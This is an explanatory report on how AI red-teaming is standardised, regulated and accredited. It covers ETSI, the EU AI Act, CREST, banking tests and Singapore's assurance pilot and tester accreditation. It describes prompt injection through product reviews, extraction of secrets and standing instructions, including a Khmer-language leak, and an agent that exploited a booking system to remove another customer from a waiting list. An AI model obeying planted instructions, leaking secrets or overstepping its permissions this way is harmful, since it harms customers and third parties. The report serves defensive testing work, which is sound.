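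The argument against a fixed method is that it makes attackers predictable. Software testers had a similar dispute over ISO's 29119 series, which many critics feared would let paperwork crowd out skilled, exploratory testing. In 2014 the International Society for Software Testing petitioned ISO to withdraw the parts already published, objecting that professional testers had never agreed on them, but ISO kept the series.

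This could weaken red-teaming more than most other testing, because red-teaming imitates attackers who do not follow a standard, and the Japanese government's exercise showed that improvising is valuable. Developers can also train their systems against a published set of attacks.

However, the documents leave plenty of room for improvisation. The 29119 process allows unscripted testing, and the proposal for Part 8 describes red-teaming as relying on human or machine "ingenuity". The greater danger is that, when money is short, companies will probably pay for the testing that an auditor can easily check. An auditor can check in minutes whether a team ran 500 listed prompts, but would struggle to judge whether it spent three days attacking imaginatively.

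The best compromise would be to standardise the report but not the attacks. Heidari's list of what to disclose and the OWASP AI Exchange's rules on coverage would be a good start, and testers should also state how much time they spent on unscripted attacks. Two such reports would still not be fully comparable, but a reader could see why they differed. Benchmarks can be used for comparison, and Part 8 rightly treats them as complementary to red-teaming. The shop could apply the same idea now by specifying a fixed number of days for unscripted attacks in its contract with the testers.

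A standard that listed particular attacks would also go out of date quickly. Part 2 took over five years to write, while MITRE now updates its catalogue of attack techniques monthly. Japan and South Korea already have their own guides. In July 2026, a ten-member network of government institutes, including those of Japan, Britain and the United States, completed its first shared guidance on evaluating AI, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Lists of attacks belong in documents like these or in MITRE's catalogue, which their publishers can revise without an international vote. Part 7 could tell testers to use a recent list and record which one they chose.

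## Security standards: ETSI's baseline for AI and accredited penetration testing

ISO's specification for red-teaming is unlikely to appear before mid-2027, but EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, already requires companies to test their AI systems. The standard, *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), contains 13 principles that cover an AI system from design to disposal. A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can leave out the control on testing if it can justify doing so, but ETSI's main testing requirements have no such exception.

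### Who has to follow ETSI's baseline

Because EN 304 223 is a European Standard, national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The Estonian catalogue entry, EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, so a company has to follow it only if the company claims conformity or a law or contract requires it to. The standard builds on a British government code of practice and on guidelines from British and American cybersecurity agencies, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

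ETSI gives different duties to "developers" and "system operators". A system operator is roughly a deployer, while developers include anyone who adapts an AI system. The online shop rents its model, but it wrote the chatbot's standing instructions and connected the refund tool, so it is probably both a developer and a system operator, with the duties of each.

### Which tests are compulsory

As in ISO's standards, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation.

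| Provision | Who | Verb | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.2.5-1 | Developer | Shall | Ensure that everything it releases has been through testing as part of a security assessment |
| 5.2.5-2 | Operator | Shall | Test the system before deploying it, with the developer's support |
| 5.2.5-2.1 | Both | Should | Use independent security testers with relevant technical skills |
| 5.2.5-3 | Developer | Should | Share its test findings with operators |
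| 5.2.5-4 | Developer | Should | Check that outputs do not let anyone work out secret parts of the model or its training data |
| 5.2.5-4.1 | Developer | Should | Check that outputs do not give anyone unintended influence over the system |
| 5.2.3-3 | Both | Shall | Re-run evaluations on released models they intend to use |
| 5.4.1-2 | Developer | Should | Treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
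| 5.4.1-3 | Developer | Should | Help operators evaluate changes to the model, for example with preview access |

The shop could conform by having its own programmers test the chatbot they built, because ETSI only recommends using independent testers. ETSI also does not define "independent", so one of the programmers' colleagues might count.

The requirement to re-run evaluations is more useful to a deployer's customers, because the deployer cannot rely on the model developer's published scores alone. But the deployer may have little to work from, since sharing findings is only a recommendation ("should") for the developer.

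None of these provisions mentions red-teaming by name, and none sets a minimum number of attacks. Another provision, 5.1.2-2, comes closer by stating that developers and operators "shall" ensure that their systems are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial attacks. A shop that had asked its chatbot only 50 ordinary questions would struggle to show that it met this requirement. But if the requirement is read literally, nobody could show that they met it for prompt injection, which has no complete fix, and ETSI accepts that some risk remains whatever controls a company applies. An assessor would therefore have to decide how much resistance is enough. ETSI has a companion document on assessing conformity, TS 104 216, and a buyer should ask which tests a supplier used to support its claim.

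After a change, ETSI requires organisations to review threats but only recommends testing again. If the shop raises its refund limit from £50 to £500, it "shall" review the threats, because ETSI requires this whenever someone changes a setting. After a major update, it "should" test again. The shop could therefore record that the higher limit makes fraud more attractive without testing whether anyone could commit it.

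### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act is legally binding. Its only explicit requirement for adversarial testing, in Article 55, applies to developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. As passed in 2024, the act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must evaluate these models with state-of-the-art methods, including carrying out and documenting adversarial tests. They must test for systemic risks, so they could comply fully without testing whether a model can be tricked into granting a shop refund.

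Different articles of the act cover high-risk systems, such as those that sift job applications or score people for credit. Providers must test these systems before release against predefined metrics and thresholds, and the systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour. A provider would probably have to attack the system to demonstrate that resistance, though the act does not call this red-teaming.

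These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation that took effect six days earlier delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates below come from Leaseurope, a leasing industry trade body, and the enforcement date comes from Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

| What the rules cover | Testing duty | Date |
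|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing | Applies since 2 August 2025; the EU's AI Office can enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Testing against set thresholds; resistance to attack | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | The same | 2 August 2028 |

The shop's help-page chatbot is in none of these rows, but that could change if the shop found a new use for it. Mills points out that a deployer that uses someone else's AI system for a high-risk purpose takes on the duties of a provider. If the shop used its chatbot to screen job applicants, it would therefore have much more testing to do by December 2027. Following ETSI's baseline would probably help with that work, but the Estonian catalogue doesn't link the baseline to any regulation, so following it may not prove compliance with the act.

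### The stages of a security test

Neither ETSI nor the act explains how to run a test. Penetration testers have worked this out over decades, and their engagements follow a fairly settled order of stages. The last column of the table lists the gaps that Sinha and colleagues found at each stage in the papers on AI and conventional red teams.

| Stage | At the shop | Absent from |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-engagement: agree the scope, threat model and rules | Decide whether testers may trigger real refunds | The AI papers |
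| Scanning: find what an attacker could reach | Discover an old staff login that still works | The AI papers |
| Vulnerability analysis: work out what is open to attack | Notice that the payment software does not check who sent a request | The AI papers |
| Exploiting ordinary software | Send the payment software a forged request for £500 | The AI papers |
| Exploiting the AI | Plant instructions in a product review | The conventional papers |

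All 99 AI papers described an attack on an AI component. This split comes from comparing published literature rather than working teams, and a researcher who publishes a new jailbreak has no client and so no reason to describe a contract. At least some practitioners do what the papers leave out. Microsoft's AI red team found a flaw in a video-processing program, and the Japanese guide spends five of its fifteen steps on planning. The gap on the conventional side may also have narrowed since the review.

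*Introducing the new CREST Penetration Testing Accreditation Standard* (King, 2025) describes what a professional firm needs for the first stage: a contract and a confidentiality agreement, a briefing with the client, a written scope, a way for the firm and client to reach each other during the test, and a plan for incidents. The list is sensible, though King's praise for the standard is unsurprising, since he works for a testing firm whose director helped to develop it.

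Sinha and colleagues add that rules of engagement should bind both sides. The testers should stay within the agreed limits and pursue the client's goals rather than whatever interests them. The client should give them legal protection for work done in good faith and let them publish their findings after a grace period. Both sides should also agree on who will warn other affected companies. If the client takes on that job, it should keep the testers informed.

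If the shop rents its model, the testers' prompts pass through its chatbot to the developer's model, and leading AI companies' terms of use often do not protect good-faith security research. The developer may suspend the shop's account during the test even if the shop has permitted the attacks. The shop should get the developer's written agreement before the test starts.

The test ends with a report, in which the testers have to show that each weakness is real and argue fairly for how much it matters. The client has to work with them on a fix. AI teams have been weakest at warning other companies. Sinha and colleagues describe a case in which researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data. OpenAI patched its model, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

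### Should the two fields merge?

The practical argument for merging the two kinds of red team is that extending existing arrangements should be cheaper than building them again. Conventional red teams already have most of what AI red teams lack: disclosure procedures, methods for imitating particular attackers, and large free collections of tools such as Kali Linux and Metasploit. Many AI tools, by contrast, are research code that nobody maintains. Conventional red teams have also adapted to new technology before, including cloud computing and internet-connected devices.

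Threat modelling would probably improve most. Some jailbreak studies measure how often a model reveals forbidden information, but not whether an attacker could find the same information with a web search. A penetration tester looking for the easiest route would check that first.

Opponents of merging AI red teams with conventional ones worry that AI is changing so fast that a structure borrowed from another field will not fit and will hold the work back. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers target whatever is weakest. That is true, but some of the harms that AI red teams look for involve no attacker. Conventional teams mostly look for harm to the organisation that hired them. A chatbot that responds coldly to someone in distress, or tells a customer to repair a heater in a dangerous way, harms someone else, and scanning will not reveal the problem.

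Sinha and colleagues would bring in psychologists or other specialists for such harms, and support testers who have to read distressing material. That seems right, provided the client pays for it. The risk in a merger is that a firm used to selling penetration tests adds a few prompts to its usual work and leaves out the specialists. The shop could guard against this by commissioning one engagement under one set of rules, with separate time in the contract to test for harms to customers.

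### Weaknesses without a patch

A conventional penetration test report usually ends with a list of things to fix. If a shop's payment software accepts forged requests, for example, a programmer fixes the flaw by adding a check. Such flaws tend to come from an isolated mistake that someone can find in the code.

When a model obeys a malicious review, its developer has no faulty line of code to correct, because the behaviour comes from training. Often the developer cannot even explain why a particular failure occurred. The developer can train the model to refuse one attack, but an attacker can reword the attack. For more than a decade, researchers have studied images altered to fool classifiers, and Sinha and colleagues report little progress in making the classifiers robust.

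Ordinary security has a few problems like this too. Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors, has no general fix, and the system that routes traffic between the internet's networks is insecure but too widely used to replace. Engineers block known attacks, make new ones harder to carry out, and add other defences around the weak part, such as the £50 limit in the shop's payment software.

Sinha and colleagues recommend that testers record the general weakness separately from each attack that exploits it. In the shop's report, one entry would cover prompt injection through product reviews and stay open. Another would cover the review that claimed a manager had approved all refunds, which the shop can block. If the report had only the second entry, a manager could mark it as fixed and believe that reviews were safe.

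Under ETSI's baseline, a developer that cannot resolve a threat "shall" tell the operators, who "shall" tell their users. A shop that follows the baseline might therefore have to tell customers that its chatbot reads reviews and can be misled by them.

### How CREST accredits a testing firm

A company that takes ETSI's advice and looks for independent testers needs some way to tell good ones from bad. CREST, a non-profit body founded in 2006, accredits security firms for particular services, such as penetration testing or incident response. CREST's *Accreditation overview* describes how a firm applies:

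1. It signs a confidentiality agreement and fills in a general application form, plus a form for each service.
2. It sends documents, including proof of insurance, a sample contract, and its procedures for quality, information security, complaints and conflicts of interest.
3. CREST reviews these and the firm's testing method, and replies within six weeks. It may also inspect the firm on site.
4. A firm that falls short has 90 days to apply again at no extra charge.
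5. Membership lasts a year, and CREST describes the annual renewal as "lighter touch".

This is mostly a review of documents, and the overview does not mention observing the firm's tests. According to CREST's *Our Accreditation Standards*, individual testers do not need CREST's own qualifications, though CREST considers whether the team has enough people with suitable skills and experience. Accredited firms may also use contractors who agree to follow their methods, so an organisation that follows the Japanese advice to ban subcontracting has to include the ban in its own contract.

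Accreditation still has some value. A firm that has to show its complaints procedure and insurance is less likely to disappear after crashing the order system, and a client can complain to CREST as well as to the firm. But the shop should ask for the names and experience of the people who will do the work, because the certificate is issued to the company rather than to them.

The British government's own scheme for penetration tests goes further: alongside its standards for companies and testing methods, NCSC's *CHECK Scheme Standard* includes one for writing reports. This is a useful precedent for a shared format for AI red-team reports.

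### Testing with AI, and testing of AI

CREST now has two AI accreditations for testers, and their names are easy to confuse. On 28 July 2026 it opened applications for the first, which is for firms that use AI in their own work. Simpson (2026), writing for CREST, describes two additions to its standards, one on how a firm governs its use of AI and one on using AI in penetration tests. Neither covers attacks on a client's AI. Poireault (2026) reports in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* that the accreditation is optional and that CREST can enforce it through its complaints and disciplinary process.

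The second followed in August and does cover the testing of clients' AI.

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
|---|---|---|
| What CREST assesses | Whether a firm uses AI responsibly when it tests | Whether a firm can test AI systems |
| What the firm might be testing | An ordinary website | The shop's chatbot |
| First group accredited | 10 firms | 4 firms |

The two groups appear to have no firm in common, based on the names in Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* and in Salivio (2026), *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*. If a shop picked one of the first ten firms because its website mentioned a CREST accreditation for AI, it would be hiring a firm whose skill at testing chatbots CREST had not assessed under the new scheme. The firm might still be excellent at it, but the shop should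 ask for the accreditation by its full name.

CREST's Security Testing of AI covers the documents a system fetches, its memory, its tools and the other software that acts on its outputs (Tarre, 2026, *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). This wide scope is much closer to that of OWASP's four-part guide than to that of ISO's draft Part 8, which limits red-teaming to prompts. Firms must also hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, so the scheme partly achieves the merger that Sinha and colleagues want.

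The scheme covers only security, however, so a firm could presumably earn accreditation without knowing how to judge whether a system is biased or responds well to someone in distress. The first group has four firms, which gives buyers little choice, and it is too early to know whether accredited firms find more problems than others do. Salivio also cautions that accrediting a tester does not make the systems it tests secure.

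### Threat-led tests of banks

Banks face some of the most demanding security tests in commercial use. TIBER-EU, a framework that the EU's central banks published in 2018, sets out how to test a bank's security by imitating real attackers. EU law now requires financial firms selected by regulators to undergo this kind of test, normally every three years.

First, an outside firm studies who is likely to attack the bank and how they work. A red team then imitates those attackers for at least 12 weeks, on the live systems that customers use. Only a small group inside the bank knows about the test, and it excludes the staff who defend the network. Afterwards, the red team and the defenders review the test together, the bank plans its repairs, and the regulator confirms that the test followed the rules. Even this confirmation does not guarantee that the bank is secure.

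The Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments* describes a similar British scheme, which has four phases and relies on CREST to accredit the testers.

Secrecy makes these tests so informative. The Japanese guide allows organisations to tell their defenders to ignore the alerts, but the bank's defenders have had no such instruction, so their response is part of the result. The attackers also don't have to treat AI as a separate subject. If the bank's customer chatbot offers the easiest way in, a realistic attacker would use it.

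The shop could not afford 12 weeks of this and does not need it. It could run a similarly secret test for one night, in which a tester sends the chatbot thousands of refund requests and only the owner knows. In the morning, the owner would check whether anyone had noticed.

Speed is a growing problem for threat-led tests. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports that CREST surveyed 26 firms that provide these tests and found that 81% used AI beyond experiments. But none of the 11 regulated providers that answered questions about autonomy let AI carry out tests on its own. They have good reason, since a mistake on a bank's live systems could affect customers. Waiting for human approval also makes the test less realistic, because it gives the defenders time they would not have against a criminal using autonomous AI. The study recommends that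 testers record such changes to the test conditions and consider how they affect the conclusions.

The interval between tests is also a problem, because a chatbot that gets a new version every month would go through 36 versions in three years. Even a yearly test by people may not be enough. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into a simulated company network without human help, though the network had no active defenders. Automated attacks after every update would cover some of the time between tests, with human testers kept for the live systems and for whatever the automated attacks find.

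## Singapore: paired tests, then accreditation of the testers

CREST judges a testing firm mostly by its documents. Singapore also accredits firms that test AI, but it first spent more than a year pairing such firms with real applications.

In February 2025, the AI Verify Foundation and its parent, the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot. They brought together 17 organisations that had built or deployed an AI application and 16 firms that specialise in testing them. About half of the 33 came from Singapore, and the rest from eight other places, including France, Britain and the United States.

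### The ground rules

The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists five rules. The application had to use a language model or a similar model that handles images or sound. It had to be live or about to go live. The tester had to come from outside the organisation, run technical tests rather than check procedures, and test the application, not just the model inside it.

On outside testing, the pilot was stricter than ISO/IEC 42001 or ETSI's baseline, neither of which requires it.

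Sixteen of the 17 applications were already live, seven of them in trial versions or with a limited group of users. Twelve served the organisation's own staff, so the pilot is less useful as a guide for an online shop whose chatbot serves the public.

IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. This probably made it easier to recruit banks and hospitals, but it means the pilot is evidence about how firms test AI, not about how many faults they find or whether the applications became safer.

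### Choosing risks, finding data and judging answers

Some pairs started with a long list of AI risks and narrowed it down. Others started by asking what would most harm the organisation and its users. The AI Verify Foundation found the second approach faster, though the deployer may later have to justify its choices to a regulator.

Most deployers worried about inaccurate or incomplete answers. Breaches of industry rules and offensive content came next, and security ranked much lower. Only seven of the 17 applications underwent red-teaming. Ten underwent simulation testing, in which software poses as realistic customers who ask unusual questions but mean no harm. This balance makes sense for tools that summarise documents for employees, though some of those also needed red-teaming. For example, the testing firm Vulcan tried to make a high-tech manufacturer's internal chatbot reveal trade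 secrets and its own standing instructions.

Thirteen of the 17 pairs had trouble finding or making suitable test data. Changi General Hospital, which uses AI to summarise medical reports, had plenty of patient records, but someone still had to label them with the right answers. For a road safety chatbot, the tester had a language model write questions from the chatbot's source document. This is quick, but questions made only this way would not show what the chatbot does when the document has no answer.

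Judging the answers was harder than it looked, because the same measure can be defined in different ways. "Faithfulness" can mean that the source supports a statement, or only that the source does not contradict it. If the shop's chatbot promises refunds within two days and the returns policy gives no time limit, the promise is faithful only under the second definition. A score that gives every fact equal weight can also mislead. A summary of a bowel examination could get nearly every fact right but give the wrong number of polyps, making it useless to the doctor.

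The hospital's tester, Softserve, dealt with this by checking the steps as well as the final summary. It compared the facts the AI had extracted with a human expert's list. Then it ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see which recommendation should have followed. Both checks used ordinary code, so they did not rely on another language model to judge the results. They took extra work, but they could show whether a bad recommendation came from a misread report or from bad reasoning.

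Most testers used a few hundred test cases, which is enough to find common faults but too few for rare ones. In a guest article in the pilot's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI writes that catching a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes about 10,000 prompts, but that many independent prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). Reaching 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000.

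Many pairs in the pilot needed 50 to 100 hours in total, over two to four weeks. That is far less than in Ofcom's fictional exercise, though most of the pilot's testers brought their own software. The pilot's figure comes from real work and suggests that a small company could afford a modest outside test.

### Changi Airport: 27,000 attacks and no pass mark

Changi Airport's chatbot, AskMax, answers travellers' questions about check-in, transit, shops and transport. One filter screens the questions and another checks the replies. Two firms tested it, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *CAG x Prism Eval x Guardrails* (2025).

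Paris-based PRISM Eval did the red-teaming. Its tool can test 17 categories of harmful behaviour, and the pair chose six, including hate, illegal activities and violence. The tool sent about 27,000 prompts to a copy of the chatbot and refined its attacks as it went. A language model scored each reply from −2, for a complete refusal, to +4, for detailed harmful information. Only a score of 3 or more counted as a successful attack. That threshold seems lenient for an airport, which could be embarrassed by a reply that scored 2.

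PRISM Eval and the airport each spent about 50 hours on the work, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the two systems. PRISM Eval upgraded its platform partway through, so the team had to adjust its scripts to finish the remaining categories. A buyer could avoid this by asking the vendor to use the same version of its tool throughout, which would also make early and late results easier to compare.

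Guardrails AI, from San Francisco, ran the simulation tests, with about 100 conversations on each topic. It looked for invented facts, toxic language and "over-refusal", where the chatbot declines a question it has the information to answer. Testing for over-refusal complements red-teaming, because a chatbot that refused every question would withstand every attack but be useless. To catch invented facts, the software split each reply into claims and looked for each one in the airport's documents. The automated judges needed three or four rounds of adjustment before they matched what the airport wanted, and people then checked a sample from every topic.

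PRISM Eval's result was the average number of steps its tool needed to get a bad reply. Nobody has agreed how many steps are enough for a public chatbot, so the airport had to judge the figure by its own expectations. PRISM Eval also compared AskMax with bare language models, but AskMax has filters and documents that those models lack.

The plan was to measure the chatbot, improve it and measure it again. The AI Verify Foundation published neither the scores nor the improvements, so outsiders cannot tell what the airport changed or whether the changes worked. Feffer and Sinha made the same complaint about the early exercises at AI developers.

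### A Malaysian chatbot: 68 prompts, ten ways

The second case was smaller and had a more unusual aim. Fourtitude, a software company, built a customer-service chatbot for utilities and public bodies in Malaysia. Its main concern was that a model trained abroad would not account for local laws and customs on race and religion. It also cared about accuracy and friendliness but did not test either.

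Fourtitude wrote 68 prompts on 34 sensitive topics because the tester, AIDX, lacked the local knowledge. AIDX then rewrote each prompt using ten attack methods, such as trying to divert the chatbot from its task, to produce 680 attacks. The whole job took about three weeks, but running the attacks took only a few days of that, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Fourtitude.ai x AIDX* (2025).

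This division of labour would suit the shop, because its refund staff know how customers cheat and a testing firm knows how to disguise a request. But the 680 attacks came from 68 prompts and ten methods, so each combination was tried only once, which is too few times to reliably find attacks that work only some of the time.

Software scored the replies for safety, and experts reviewed only the high-risk replies with low scores. The experts could therefore correct false alarms, but they would never have seen an offensive reply that the software had passed. This matters more here than in most tests, because the test was motivated by the concern that foreign software might not recognise what offends Malaysians.

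AIDX found that an attack success rate meant little on its own, so it ran the same attacks on the bare model, Anthropic's Claude. The application had a lower attack success rate than the bare model. The AI Verify Foundation published the comparison only with disguised figures, so the size of the gap is unknown. AIDX also had difficulty telling proper refusals from excessive ones, so some of the improvement may have come from the application refusing more questions. Testing it with harmless questions, such as ones about religious holidays, would have helped to identify excessive refusals.

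The foundation does not report any change that Fourtitude made as a result. In a later round of the programme, a different tester, Dynamo AI, tested a multilingual customer-support chatbot from Fourtitude.

### The Starter Kit

IMDA turned these lessons into a voluntary guide, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). Companies that follow it identify the risks and set thresholds, run the tests, and then assess the results. The draft covered four risks. Version 1.0, published in January 2026 after a consultation with more than 60 companies, added a fifth, bias in decisions.

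| Risk | Tests of the whole application | Parts to examine |
|---|---|---|
| Invented or inaccurate answers | Ask about its subject, and about things outside it | Document search |
| Bias in decisions | Compare results between groups; change one personal detail and ask again | Model, standing instructions, input filters |
| Undesirable content | See what it produces, how often and how easily; check for over-refusal | Filters, standing instructions |
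| Data leaks | See what it reveals, how often and how easily; check for over-refusal | Filters, standing instructions |
| Adversarial prompts | Attack it directly, and through material that it reads | Filters, standing instructions |

Testers begin with the whole application, as a customer would use it, and examine its parts mainly when the results are disappointing. They test separately for attacks planted in material the application reads, such as a product review. This approach is clearer than the draft of ISO/IEC 42119-8, the international standard that IMDA and EnterpriseSG put forward three months later.

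Adversarial testing is one of the five risks, and red-teaming is also one of the kit's two general methods, along with benchmarking. Red-teaming comes after benchmarking, to look for blind spots and further test the weaknesses that the benchmarks found. Microsoft recommends the opposite order, starting with open-ended attacks and measuring afterwards.

Microsoft's order seems better for the shop, because no public benchmark contains its refund rules. IMDA accepts this point for data leaks and recommends no ready-made benchmark for them, because each application holds different secrets. For common problems such as hate speech, good lists already exist, and paying people to rediscover what is on them would be wasteful.

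The kit has no universal pass mark. Each organisation has to set its own threshold because, according to IMDA, a medical application needs more accuracy than one that handles general enquiries. This is reasonable, but a customer learns little from the claim "tested with the Starter Kit" unless the supplier also discloses the threshold and the score.

In October 2026 IMDA added a kit for testing agents. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety*, reports that the kit covers which tools an agent used, what information it read and whether it stayed within its permissions. In one of IMDA's examples, a user asked an agent to book a gym class in Australia, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed somebody else from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the agent had completed its task could have missed the harm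 to the other customer.

### From pilot to Sandbox

The pilot continues as the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. By May 2026, it had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 places, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot's 17 applications, since the latest group had 13. Thirteen more in a year is slow growth, but the new applications are more varied, including a hiring agent, a tool that trains medical students to show empathy, and a chatbot that offers children emotional support.

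Tests in the Sandbox run on the deployer's or the tester's own systems, not in an environment the Sandbox supplies. Participants must publish their methods, difficulties and effort, but the results stay private, as they did in the pilot. Testers may charge a fee, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) mentioned plans to pay part of it for some deployers. Regulators can observe a test unless the participant objects, but they do not certify the application afterwards.

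The Sandbox also accepts only applications that will teach the organisers something new. This is a sensible use of public money, but it may exclude a shop with an ordinary chatbot.

### The same application in English and Khmer

One of the latest Sandbox tests covered a Thai company's internal chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A public contest has shown why testing a chatbot in all these forms is worthwhile.

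IMDA held its first red-teaming challenge in late 2024, on stereotypes in Asian languages. In the 2026 challenge, on data leaks, more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract secrets from simulated applications, in English and regional languages. Each application held a specific secret, so it was clear whether an attack had worked.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) compares two successful attacks on the same application. In English, the participant needed 1.09 hours and 58 techniques, and eventually succeeded by arguing that the application's own instructions were not to worry about security. In Khmer, the main language of Cambodia, asking whether the application knew any special words was enough.

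IMDA suggests that the application did not connect "special words" in Khmer with the information it was supposed to protect. This is only one example, and IMDA presumably picked it because the gap was so large. The two attacks also used different questions, so part of the difference may be luck. IMDA has promised a full report later in 2026, which should show whether the pattern holds across the seven tasks.

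The result fits the NIST exercise, where Llama's safeguards also failed in several languages other than English. The shop should therefore test the chatbot even in languages it never advertised it in, because an attacker can use any language.

### Who accredits the testers

Participants in the pilot had asked for a way to recognise competent testers. On 18 May 2026, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, and on 14 October IMDA named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

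All five firms had tested applications in the pilot, so they have relevant experience, although the foundation never saw the results of that work. Another firm, Asenion, had also shown interest in May. It was not in the first group, but it may not have applied yet.

The foundation assesses five things, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*:

- whether the firm can perform the specific tests it claims to offer, judged against guidelines such as the Starter Kit
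- its track record, with a commitment to do business in Singapore
- its finances
- its capacity to do the work
- whether the business it declares matches what it can really do.

Accreditation lasts 12 months, and firms must then apply again. That is sensible, because a method of attack can go out of date within a year. Firms pay no application or accreditation fee, which helps small specialists and means that the foundation does not depend on money from the firms it judges. It still has a reason to judge them generously, because it wants the testing market to grow and offers to introduce accredited firms to customers.

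IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, said the accreditation recognises specific skills and does not mean a firm can test every type of AI system, according to AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026). A firm might be good at catching invented answers but have little experience with prompt injection. A buyer should therefore ask for the accreditation's documented scope as well as the certificate.

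The AI Verify Foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee or certify that an AI system is safe. An accredited firm's assessment covers a defined set of risks in the system as it was when tested. It does not cover later updates, newly emerging risks, differences in how a company deploys the system, or risks from connecting it to other companies' software. The buyer remains responsible for any remaining risk.

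The exclusion of connected software is the most serious of these for the shop. A chatbot does little damage until it can reach the payment system, which the shop probably bought from someone else. The shop would have to write tests of connected software into the contract, or use a firm with CREST's accreditation for security testing of AI, which covers tools and connected software.

Accreditation also does not make two firms' results comparable. Participants in the pilot wanted two testers to reach the same result on the same system, but accredited firms can still choose different attacks, judges and thresholds. The foundation could find out how much this matters by giving one application to all five firms and comparing their reports. This would be inexpensive and far more informative than another round of case studies with the results removed.

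### Britain's plan to certify people

Britain had a similar aim but chose a different starting point. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), counts more than 524 companies in Britain's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. DSIT expects the market to exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removes the barriers to AI adoption. Outside testers and auditors make up a fairly small part of the market.

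The roadmap lists problems with quality, skills, access to information and innovation. Buyers struggle to tell good assurance from bad. Few people combine the technical, legal and social knowledge the work needs, and companies are reluctant to show outsiders their models and data. Access to information was also a problem in the Singapore pilot, where confidentiality, privacy or security rules hindered testing in five of the 17 cases.

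DSIT considered certifying assurance methods and accrediting firms, but preferred to begin with professional certification, which applies to individuals. The other two routes are difficult mainly because they need settled standards to judge against, and AI assurance has few. A professional scheme can start with a code of ethics and a list of skills, and add technical requirements later.

Because standards were lacking, Singapore wrote its own guide and accredited firms against it. This was faster, and buyers had five accredited firms to choose from within 14 months of Britain's roadmap. But a firm can keep its accreditation after its best tester leaves, whereas a professional certificate stays with the tester. Even an excellent tester will find little in two days with no access to the logs, so a buyer would ideally want both an accredited firm and certified testers.

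Britain has since made progress on a related problem, how to vet AI auditors. In November 2025, after a pilot of its own, the national accreditation service UKAS accredited BSI as its first certifier for ISO/IEC 42001. BSI (2025) warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked AI auditors. This accreditation does not help buyers find a good red team, though.

The roadmap's future is less certain. The UK government's website now labels it as a publication of Keir Starmer's government, which left office in 2026, and the new government may have other priorities.

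## One system under every guide and standard

A company that has found a good tester still has to decide what to ask for, and the guides and standards differ on this. Suppose an insurer runs a customer assistant on a bought-in model. The assistant uses RAG to answer from policy documents and customers' letters. It can also change customer records, including the bank account that receives claim payments.

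The online shop could limit its losses to £50 a refund, but the insurer has no such limit. One false change of bank details could send a £20,000 payment to a thief, and the insurer might not notice until the customer asked where the money was. The assistant can also cause harm without an attacker, for instance by telling a customer that a policy covers floods when it doesn't.

### What the insurer would have to do

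In both tables, "silent" means that the source gives no advice on the point.

| Source | Scope | Staff | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Info-Tech Research Group | Whichever systems the insurer names | Experts in AI, compliance, security, data and ethics | Four, all before the attacks |
| Forrester | Application, infrastructure and release pipeline | Silent | Attack a prototype, then the finished system |
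| OWASP's 2025 guide | Model, the insurer's additions, surrounding software, and people's use of it | AI engineers, security experts and, if possible, ethics or compliance | Threat model, agreed metrics, four kinds of test |
| Japan's guide | Whole system, by risk scenario | Attack planner, system's manager, insurance experts, senior management | Fifteen |
| Microsoft's advice to customers | Model and application, with safeguards off and on | People who think like attackers, and ordinary users | Open-ended attacks, a list of harms, then measurement |
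| NIST's profile | 12 risk categories, without fraud | Public, experts, a mixture, or people with AI | Four functions; silent on how to run an attack |
| ISO/IEC 42001 with 42119-2 | Whatever the insurer's risk assessment selects | Left to the insurer | Plan, design, run and report |
| ETSI's baseline | Whole system, before deployment | Preferably testers with relevant skills | Silent |
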